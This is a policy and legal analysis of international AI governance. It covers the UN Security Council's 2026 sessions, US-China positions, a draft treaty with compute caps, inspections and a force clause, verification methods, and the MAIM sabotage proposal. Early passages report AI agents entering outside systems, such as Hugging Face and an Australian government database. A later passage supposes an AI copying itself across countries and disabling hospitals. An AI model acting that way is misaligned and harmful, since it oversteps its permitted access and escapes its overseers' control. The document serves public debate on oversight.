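France brought Bengio and the heads of three AI companies before the Council on 23 September 2026. The meeting was the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Earlier that year, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had entered outside computer systems several times.

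Bengio told the ambassadors that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to continue. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. He called for government licensing of frontier AI, a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

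Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", Arab News reported. He worried about its use to make biological weapons, and about AI advancing beyond its developers' control. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed that states begin with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would set up ways to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, adopt common tests, and notify each other of incidents serious enough to affect global security.

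Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe and under control. He wanted common standards for measuring what AI systems can do, and said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. He suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do. He was also wary of frightening stories about AI, and thought the biggest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful systems.

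Amodei's verification proposal comes closest to international access, because one state can hardly check another's commitments without evidence from inside the other's laboratories. The records Delangue proposed would help after an incident but would show little about a model still in training. The briefers mostly wanted governments to agree on new arrangements, which would not require an order from the Council.

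### Who should make the rules

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said AI should develop no faster than people's ability to understand and control its risks. He wanted states to write common rules through the UN and create a global system of governance, Xinhua reported. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not leave the protection of the public to technology companies. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The G20, a group of large economies, cannot issue binding orders, but the United States and China do not have the formal veto there that the UN Charter gives them in the Security Council.

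Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", repeating a line from Trump's speech to the General Assembly the day before. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, but American officials now use the word for advanced AI in general, so the refusal covers models that companies are already training.

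Yeni Safak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that Kratsios argued for national regulation. He said the American people's representatives would pass laws on their behalf, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. He wanted countries to build their own infrastructure and expertise, and thought international cooperation should focus on sharing good practice. He did not think rapid progress justified pausing development or creating "new global governance structures".

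This argument has some force. Voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but not the Security Council. A national regulator can also search a company's premises and compel it to hand over records, which no international body can do without the state's help. But a mistake by an American company can harm people who have no vote in the United States. Australia's prime minister said on the day of the meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. If every country regulated only for its own people, Australians would depend on American officials to take foreign victims seriously.

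China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also appealed to sovereignty, but for a different purpose. He said every country had the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services according to its needs and the market. He objected to exclusive groups that force countries to choose sides. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their lead through monopoly. Xinhua reported that he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries. He also called for stronger regulation, emergency plans and cross-border cooperation.

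China had made a similar case in a position paper submitted to a UN meeting on cyber security in July 2026. Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026) reports that the paper defended each country's right to choose its own path for developing AI and proposed a global standard and system for testing the cyber security risks of large models. If Chinese developers had to submit unreleased models to foreign testers, this would give the testers real access. But a common standard could equally let each government test its own companies' models and announce the results.

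China's argument serves its interests. American export controls restrict its access to chips, and in the General Assembly the votes of its many partners among developing countries count as much as those of America's allies. If every state may choose its own path, China can also refuse foreign inspectors in Shanghai. It does not appear to have offered to admit any in either its statement to the Council or the position paper.

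The United States and China disagree much more about who should discuss AI than about who should control their own companies. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. These three permanent members have taken positions that would be hard to reconcile with compulsory inspection.

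### Two months later

The Council returned to AI on 24 November 2026, but this time Latvia, which held the presidency, had chosen the theme of resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) lists planned topics ranging from early warning to peacekeeping and recovery after a war. Representatives of 85 states took part, along with the president of the Red Cross and a Microsoft vice-president, according to VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026).

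Guterres went beyond the debate's theme and asked for common minimum requirements for frontier AI, common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, and eventually an international framework with "credible and independent oversight". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he compared AI companies to the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power, which people trust because governments hold them to account. He did not explain how independent overseers would enter a country that refused them access.

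In TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*, Russia's ambassador says the UN Charter and the responsibility of states remain as relevant as ever. India insisted that the use of new technology in conflicts must respect sovereignty, but was also gravely concerned about terrorists misusing AI (ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026)). Judging by resolution 1540, the Council would find it easiest to agree on misuse by terrorists.

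### Could AI development threaten the peace?

The Council has never found AI to be a threat to the peace, as Article 39 would require before it could order anyone to stop training a model. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls the article's implications for AI "underdeveloped" and recommends that the Council clarify them. Article 39 does not require a violation of international law, so the Council could act against a danger even if nobody had broken that law.

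France argued in September that AI puts dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry within reach of more people. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains that this is a good reason for the Council to discuss frontier AI, because the Council already deals with the spread of chemical and biological weapons. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* went further, saying that a loss of control over AI falls "squarely within" the Council's mandate. The diplomat was especially worried that interacting algorithms might start a war. But a subject can be suitable for debate without being a threat to the peace, and whether AI development is such a threat depends on what the developer or government is doing.

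#### A state arms itself with AI

If a government built a large force of AI-guided drones and threatened to attack its neighbour, the Council could easily find a threat to the peace, mainly because of the threatened attack. It could do the same if soldiers flew the drones by hand. If the government had only built the drones, the case would be much weaker. States are generally free to arm themselves, as the Nicaragua judgment confirmed, so the Council would have to explain why this country's weapons threatened peace when similar weapons elsewhere did not.

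AI in the command of nuclear weapons is a more plausible candidate, because a faulty warning could start an unwanted war. But all five permanent members have nuclear weapons, and any of them could veto an inspection of its own command system. China and the United States agreed in 2024 that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a political commitment, and neither country can inspect the other's systems to check it.

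The Council could more easily act against a smaller state, but a permanent member might protect it. North Korea is already under sanctions, for example, but Russia used its veto to end the work of the experts who monitored them. If North Korea gave AI a role in launching its missiles, the Council would have ample grounds to find a threat to peace but might still fail to agree on a response.

#### A laboratory loses control

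The Council would have the strongest case for finding a threat to the peace if an AI system copied itself to servers in several countries and began to disable hospitals or power grids, and its developer could not stop it. The harm would not need to be intentional, since the Council treated the Ebola outbreak as a threat to the peace. The Council could demand provisional measures under Article 40, such as shutting down the affected servers and preserving the developer's records, and could order other states to cut their connections to the system.

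The incidents of 2026 were much less serious. An agent that breaks into one company or reads a government database may have caused a crime or a diplomatic dispute, but the Council would struggle to show that it endangered international peace. The Center on International Cooperation also points out that the Council normally deals with conduct that can be attributed to identifiable actors. After an AI incident, much of the evidence would be on the developer's computers, and a government that denied losing control could withhold it.

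The veto's effect depends on whether the host state wants help. If an American company lost control of an AI system and the United States asked other countries to disconnect it, the Council could act quickly. If copies were running in a state without a veto that refused to shut them down, the United States might even propose ordering it to do so. The veto would block action where outside inspectors would be most useful, when the American government insisted that the company had the problem under control but other states believed it did not.

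#### A company trains a frontier model

The hardest case is ordinary frontier training, in which a licensed company uses more compute than before to train a better model, nothing has gone wrong, and experts disagree about whether anything will. Supporters of a finding could argue that the Council should not wait for a disaster it may be unable to reverse. They could cite resolution 1540 as a precedent for acting early, as well as Bengio's description of the dangers of AI as "real and imminent".

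Frontier models, unlike the weapons in resolution 1540, have many lawful uses. The Council would be taking a large step if it called a whole industry a threat to the peace because one of its future products might be one. A finding limited to a particular model would be easier to defend if tests had shown that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and its developer had failed to secure it.

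The United States and China would each have to support, or at least not veto, a finding that their own leading companies threatened the peace. Kratsios told the Council that fast progress was no reason to pause, so an American veto would be almost certain. A resolution about training in smaller states might avoid that problem, but many likely hosts have powerful friends. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, for example, belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. The Council might then act only against a state that neither the United States nor China wanted to protect. That state could reasonably object that the Council had not treated much larger data centres in California and China as threats to the peace.

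The veto is weaker under Chapter VI, where parties to a dispute must abstain from voting. If Australia had a dispute with the United States over an AI incident, the United States might have to abstain from a vote on an Article 34 investigation. Members have rarely applied this rule, partly because they can argue over whether there is a dispute. Even if the vote succeeded, the United States could keep the investigators out.

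### What other UN bodies can do

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, where AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the general debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier. The Assembly could recommend that states limit frontier training or admit inspectors. Since 1950 it has also claimed the right to recommend collective measures when a veto prevents the Council from acting. A recommendation backed by a large majority would put political pressure on a government that refused to comply, but the refusal would still be legal.

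In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel, which Bengio co-chairs, is meant to give every government the same evidence. It has already published a brief describing the attack on Hugging Face. Its reports could help states agree on what happened in an incident, and perhaps make an Article 39 finding easier to justify. But the panel cannot compel companies to hand over records or unreleased models, so it knows least about the projects that inspectors would most want to see.

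The Global Dialogue gives every country a say in discussions about AI, including countries with no large AI developers. China welcomed the two new bodies as a significant step forward (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). Governments may eventually use the Dialogue to prepare common standards, as Guterres hopes, but it cannot impose them. The United States has said that international discussions must not "drift towards global governance".

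### China's new organisation

China proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025. Fu told the Council in September 2026 that the World AI Cooperation Organization now existed in Shanghai. He described it as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and said more countries were welcome to join.

In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, proposes a treaty organisation that would go beyond a platform for cooperation by setting safety standards and monitoring compliance. Its rules would cover only civil AI. States would first agree on a general framework, then add stricter protocols as they became willing to accept them. A fund to help poorer members obtain the technology and a shared pool of computing resources would give governments without large AI companies a reason to join.

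The benefits would be much less attractive to the United States, which already has the companies and the chips. The United States would also have to trust an organisation based in its main rival's largest city. Huang acknowledges that the IAEA's Statute took years to negotiate and that members with different interests often reach deadlock. His gradual approach might attract more members, but states could join for the technology and never accept the protocols that allowed monitoring.

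### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

China and the United States have made more progress by talking directly. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed ways to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then met in Washington. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

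Trump made clear that he was not offering access to American laboratories. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he said the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". He also said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

War on the Rocks (2026), a publication on security policy, notes that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement and compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures. These were voluntary steps meant to reduce the risk that rivals would fight by mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. But a government can easily abandon such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

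According to VOA (2026), the incident channel was still not operating in mid-November, and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said the governments would use their talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met there, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which China opposed.

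Global Times (2026) reported that, at the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. According to the Chinese account, both sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and there has since been no clear public sign that the incident channel has started working.

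If a laboratory lost control of a system, a prompt warning through a working channel might give the other country time to protect its networks, and would make it less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But each government would decide what to report and when. A government that wanted to hide a failure, or had not yet noticed one, would send no warning, and the other would have no right to inspect the laboratory.

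## A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI incidents, but neither has offered the other a right to inspect anything. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, have drafted a treaty that would create such a right and let parties use force against a state that tried to build superintelligence. No government has adopted the draft, but it deals with inspection and force far more explicitly than other proposals.

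The draft exists in two versions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Its drafters acknowledge that they are "not well-versed in international law". The second version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), has a different system of control.

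Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades, and that the halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They acknowledge that no government is ready to sign, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September 2026 resembles the first of these.

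### Limits on training

Both versions ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the compute used for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 at about 20 times that limit. Developers could keep running models that already exceed the limit, but could not train any pre-treaty model for more than another 10²³ operations. Runs below 10²² operations would need no approval. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

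The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build such a system, whatever the real purpose. This presumption makes force much easier to justify, because the treaty allows force against attempts to build superintelligence.

Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, too little to require approval. So the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips.

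The research restrictions would be very hard to verify. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. But they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

### Registering and concentrating the chips

A government would have to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities and list their locations, serial numbers and network connections. It would have to update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but inspectors would monitor them continuously.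 If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the treaty, which would give chip importers a reason to join. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims and most governments do not recognise as a state. The drafters suggest copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities through an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

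Putting chips in fewer places makes them easier to watch and easier to destroy. The book's version says this is an advantage. It cites Iran, which agreed in the 2015 nuclear deal to keep its working centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, both of which were bombed in June 2025. The November version omits the example here but still says that concentrated chips are easier to "surveil and disable". A government that saw what happened to Iran could reasonably regard the register as a list of targets.

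### Who would control the inspectors

The book's version would create an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the OPCW and open to all states. The November version gives most of the power to the United States and China.

| | Book's version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | Fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council | The United States and China at first |
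| Approval of a challenge inspection | A majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, though it can ask for more time | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Information about declared training | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | A technical body passes everything to the United States and China |
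| Amendments to the treaty | Any party can block them | The council decides |

Under the book's version, eight of the fifteen council members could send inspectors into the United States or China even if that country voted against it. Under the November version, either country could block an inspection on its own territory or a friend's, much as it can now use its veto in the Security Council. Scher and colleagues argue that their council reflects who holds power over AI. The November version would probably be easier for the two governments to accept, and a refusal would at least warn the other country that something might be wrong. But neither country could be forced to accept a challenge inspection, although most frontier AI companies are based in the two countries.

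Smaller states would give up much more. A French or Indian company would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors for a medium-sized training run. The US and China could also amend the treaty without any other party's consent. Amendments to the UN Charter also bind members that opposed them, but only after two thirds of all members have ratified them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. A state that disliked an amendment to the AI treaty could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its registered chips and advanced chip-making equipment.

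The November version is also unclear about who can get access to a developer's model. The technical body may ask a developer for copies of its model during and after training, and must pass all the information it receives to the American and Chinese governments. But under another article, no party gains access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators would have to decide which rule prevails, because companies in either country would be very unlikely to let the other country's government have their models' weights.

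### Satellites, whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Parties would monitor one another using their own national technical means, and would promise not to interfere with this monitoring or conceal activity from it. In data covering 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against such interference, all in agreements between two states. Scher and colleagues point to similar wording in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is open to all states but has never entered into force.

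The draft's definition of national technical means covers "cyber" capabilities as well as satellites. A company that keeps foreign intelligence agencies out of its network could therefore count as interfering with verification. The draft requires parties to observe generally recognised principles of international law, but states disagree about which kinds of hacking those principles forbid.

Whistleblowers would have unusually strong protection. Parties could not dismiss, prosecute or threaten anyone who in good faith gave credible information about a violation, and non-disclosure agreements would not apply. Other parties would offer the whistleblower and their family asylum and safe passage. Informants were very valuable to inspectors in Iraq and Syria, but the drafters say neither the NPT nor IAEA safeguards protect them. Because informants could go directly to another party, the treaty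 would bar the United States from prosecuting an American official who told Chinese intelligence about a hidden American project. It is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to that.

Any party could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. *Article X* of the book's version requires the host to open the site within 24 hours of the agency's call, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention can allow about five days. Before the site opens, officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Both versions allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory, though the council can change the number. The host must approve the inspectors, so it could cause delay unless both sides had agreed on the list beforehand.

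### What can be seen without entering

A state can learn a lot from outside about where another state keeps its chips, but much less about what the chips are computing. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about seven megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines, substations and waste heat of a site that size. Some factories use as much power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might also have to visit aluminium smelters.

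The table uses their figures for how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the training limits, and their targets for registering them.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Are satellites and aircraft useful? | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Very | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Very | Day 1 |
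| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Somewhat | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | No | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | No | Year 2 |

The largest clusters are easy to find but could be used to break the limit before inspectors arrived, so the draft stations inspectors there permanently. The smallest are almost impossible to find from outside but would take months or years to break the limit. Hidden clusters of around 1,000 chips may be the biggest problem, because satellites could miss them and they could be used to break the limit in less than two weeks. The targets also conflict with the draft's text, which gives parties 120 days to register even the smallest covered clusters.

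Sales records would help inspectors find some of the hidden chips, but not smuggled ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a cluster of the largest size in the table.

Knowing where the chips are does not show whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one state cannot reliably learn what another's computers are doing without that state's cooperation. They propose installing purpose-built verification devices in data centres and creating a separate data centre that both sides have checked. The separate centre would test whether the computations followed the rules without revealing a company's secrets.

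Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that armed forces will use AI for secret work. These assumptions make their estimate fairly cautious about the technology, but it depends on governments paying for the effort. Scher is one of the report's many authors, so the report is not fully independent support for his own draft treaty.

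Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring tools inside the chips to take two to five more years, though weaker ones could be ready within months. Until then, they would rely on people, cameras and simple physical restrictions. For example, inspectors could require slow cables, because training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. But this method will stop working if developers learn to train models over slow connections, as Harack and colleagues assume they will.

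An AI treaty signed soon would therefore need inspectors in the buildings for its first few years. If a state wanted to keep them out, satellite pictures or remote monitoring would not be an adequate substitute.

### Article XII and the use of force

Article XII is almost identical in the two versions. It applies when there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence or about to try. Any party may then take "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres.

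Under the draft treaty, the action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the party taking it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. That party must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

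Each party would decide for itself when to attack, and the treaty's council would review the attack only afterwards. Under the November version, the council decides by consensus, so it could not find against the United States or China without that country's agreement.

Scher and colleagues note that most similar treaties leave the possibility of force unstated. They state it because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think a government is less likely to cheat if it knows that force may follow. Stating it also lets them set limits on the use of force. This second reason is stronger, because governments have bombed weapons programmes without any such clause, and a duty to publish the aims of an attack would at least let others hold the attacker to them. But an open threat could also persuade a suspicious government to stay out of the treaty or bury its data centres.

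The drafters base Article XII on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and argue that superintelligence may develop too fast for a state to wait. But most governments reject preventive force, and a company training a model is not carrying out an armed attack, even if the model could do more harm than an attack. The drafters' precedents include the bombings of Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025, neither of which the Security Council authorised.

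### States outside the treaty and states pressed into it

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains most of the rules that decide whom a treaty binds and whether it is valid. China is a party to the convention. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 requires the state to accept any such obligation expressly in writing. A country that stayed out of the AI treaty could therefore train a model with 10²⁵ operations without violating the treaty. The parties could usually refuse to sell that country chips, but their agreement with each other would not give them a right to bomb it.

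Scher and colleagues want force to remain an option against a state that has left the treaty. They cite the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea after it withdrew from the NPT. But North Korea was still bound by the UN Charter, and the Council was the body that acted. The example supports asking the Council for a resolution, but it does not support an attack by a single government.

A Security Council resolution against a smaller state might be easier to obtain if the United States and China had agreed on the treaty, because two of the five members with a veto would probably not use it. The Council could then order that state to stop training or authorise force against it, and Article 34 would not matter. A resolution against the United States or China would still face a veto.

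Scher and colleagues expect to attract reluctant governments with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and to use economic sanctions if necessary. Sanctions would probably not make the treaty void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, which covers treaties obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force. When states negotiated the convention, a group of developing countries tried to extend Article 52 to economic and political pressure, but settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

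The threat of force in Article XII poses a greater risk to the treaty's validity. A government might join mainly because the parties had said they might bomb data centres in countries that stayed out. It could later argue that its consent was obtained by an unlawful threat. That argument might fail without proof of a specific threat, since the International Court of Justice refused in 1973 to consider a vague charge of this kind by Iceland. But the threat would be easier to prove the more openly the parties used Article XII to deter outsiders.

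### The Charter comes first

Article 103 of the UN Charter puts Charter duties above duties under other treaties, so a party that bombed a data centre in violation of the Charter's ban on force could not excuse itself by citing the draft treaty's Article XII. The other parties' promise not to treat the attack as aggression would not make it lawful either.

If Article XII permitted aggression, the whole treaty could be void, including the chip register and the inspections. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if, when concluded, it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The UN's International Law Commission counts the ban on aggression among these rules. Under Article 44 of the Convention, such a conflict voids the entire treaty, not only the provision that causes it.

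Judges would probably try to avoid this result by reading Article XII as allowing only the force that the Charter already allows. The treaty would survive, but Article XII would give the parties no new right to attack. Removing military action from the list and keeping the referral to the Security Council would therefore make little legal difference, though the drafters would lose the open deterrent they want.

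### Can a state agree in advance to be attacked?

Article XII could still help justify force against a state that had joined the treaty, because the other parties could argue that the state had consented. A government can lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, and force used within the terms of a valid invitation does not violate the state's sovereignty. It is less clear whether a government can give that consent years ahead and still be bound by it if it later objects.

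The best-known example is Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding act, adopted in 2000. It gives the Union the right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state must first approve the intervention by consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority. African governments accepted this partly because of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which outside powers had done little to stop.

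Supporters of Article 4(h) argue that states consented to intervention by joining the African Union, so an intervention would not break the ban on force. Others reply that consent must still exist when the troops arrive, and that a government fighting them has plainly withdrawn it. The UN Charter also forbids regional organisations from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. In 2005 the African Union accepted that it needed the Council's approval, but said this could come afterwards in urgent cases.

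The African Union has never used its power to intervene under Article 4(h). In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, where political violence had killed hundreds of people, and threatened to seek an intervention under Article 4(h) if the government refused to admit it. Burundi's president said his country would fight the troops. Although their governments had accepted the rule in advance, the heads of state decided in January 2016 not to send the force without Burundi's consent.

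Article 4(h) is also much narrower than Article XII. It requires a collective decision before any action, applies only to members, and covers three crimes that were already unlawful everywhere. Under Article XII, one government could attack over a training run based on its own intelligence. A closer precedent is the 1960 treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey each take "action" to preserve Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on the treaty when it invaded the island in 1974, and lawyers still disagree about whether "action" included force.

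A more defensible clause would apply only to parties to the treaty, name the violations that could lead to force, and require the treaty's council to vote first. Many lawyers would still deny that it could override a government's objection when force was about to be used. Scher and colleagues mention another option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's registered clusters. Using a switch would probably not count as armed force, and consent would be harder to withdraw because the switch would already be installed.

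### Slower ways to build an inspectorate

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would develop in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test new frontier models and then learn to share their data and methods. Governments would then agree on common safeguards at international AI summits. Next, the agency would check compliance, initially by comparing companies' published policies with the rules and with independent findings, and later by trying out remote monitoring. In the last phase, it would send people to data centres, at first to confirm that nobody had tampered with the monitoring features in the chips.

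Belfield's plan would impose a much lighter burden than the MIRI draft. He wrote when several governments were using 10²⁶ operations as the level for extra scrutiny, a hundred times the threshold for MIRI's ban, and he expected the rules to affect only five to ten very large companies. The agency would promote AI as well as monitor it, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Belfield answers the objection that software is too intangible to inspect by pointing to the enormous amounts of hardware and electricity that frontier training requires. But he acknowledges that his plan would be much less useful if better algorithms or distributed training reduced those requirements.

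Belfield proposes a separate agreement that would give states a reason to cooperate by barring countries that did not meet the agency's standards from importing the most advanced chips. This might work well for a state that depends on imports, but it gives the United States little reason to admit inspectors, and China's reason to do so weakens as its own chip industry improves. The first phases also assume that national institutes and summits will gradually produce binding rules. The United States told the Security Council in September 2026 that it wanted no new global governance structures, so cooperation might continue for years without reaching the phase in which inspectors enter data centres.

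Belfield discusses the alternative of certifying countries instead of inspecting individual companies and data centres, much as international bodies check national aviation authorities. Governments might accept this more readily because foreign officials would see far less of a developer's work. But the system would depend on the national regulator being competent and honest, and would be weakest if the government were running a secret project.

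Andersson Sundén and colleagues would start with a permanent network to monitor electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and then add on-site inspections. Unusual computing activity could trigger an inspection without any government accusing another. Governments could also request inspections, and inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites. The arms control record gives some support to this order, since international inspectorates have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly.

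The automatic trigger would need a reliable alarm. A sudden rise in electricity use could come from a banned training run, a popular new product or computing a weather forecast. An alarm that was too sensitive would keep sending inspectors to disturb lawful businesses, while a developer could avoid setting off one that was not sensitive enough by spreading its work across several sites.

The Uppsala researchers borrow the idea of a permanent network from the nuclear test ban treaty, whose stations detect explosions. But even under that treaty, inspectors could visit only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approved. Governments would probably insist on a similar vote before foreign inspectors could enter one of their data centres over an odd electricity reading, and they would then be back to accusing one another.

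## Proposals to sabotage a rival state's AI project

A government that cannot inspect a rival's AI project might try to disable it instead. Some strategists expect the United States and China to do this to each other without any treaty, and think the threat of sabotage could keep both from building superintelligence. Their proposals raise legal questions that a bombing raid does not, because much of the sabotage would take place over computer networks and leave no visible damage.

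### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. If a government's rival is close to building superintelligence, the rival may lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps gain weapons that nobody else can match. Either outcome threatens the government's survival, so *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the government will disable the project first. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because it would destroy both.

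Proponents of sabotage most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Each generation of systems would design a better one, so a lead of a few months could grow too large for a rival to close. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that no government could safely rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They also think frontier projects are currently easy to disrupt, because such projects need huge data centres that are hard to hide, and most companies guard their work poorly.

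Hendrycks and his co-authors propose ways to make the standoff less dangerous. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and start with mild responses that left time to back down. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a bid for dominance.

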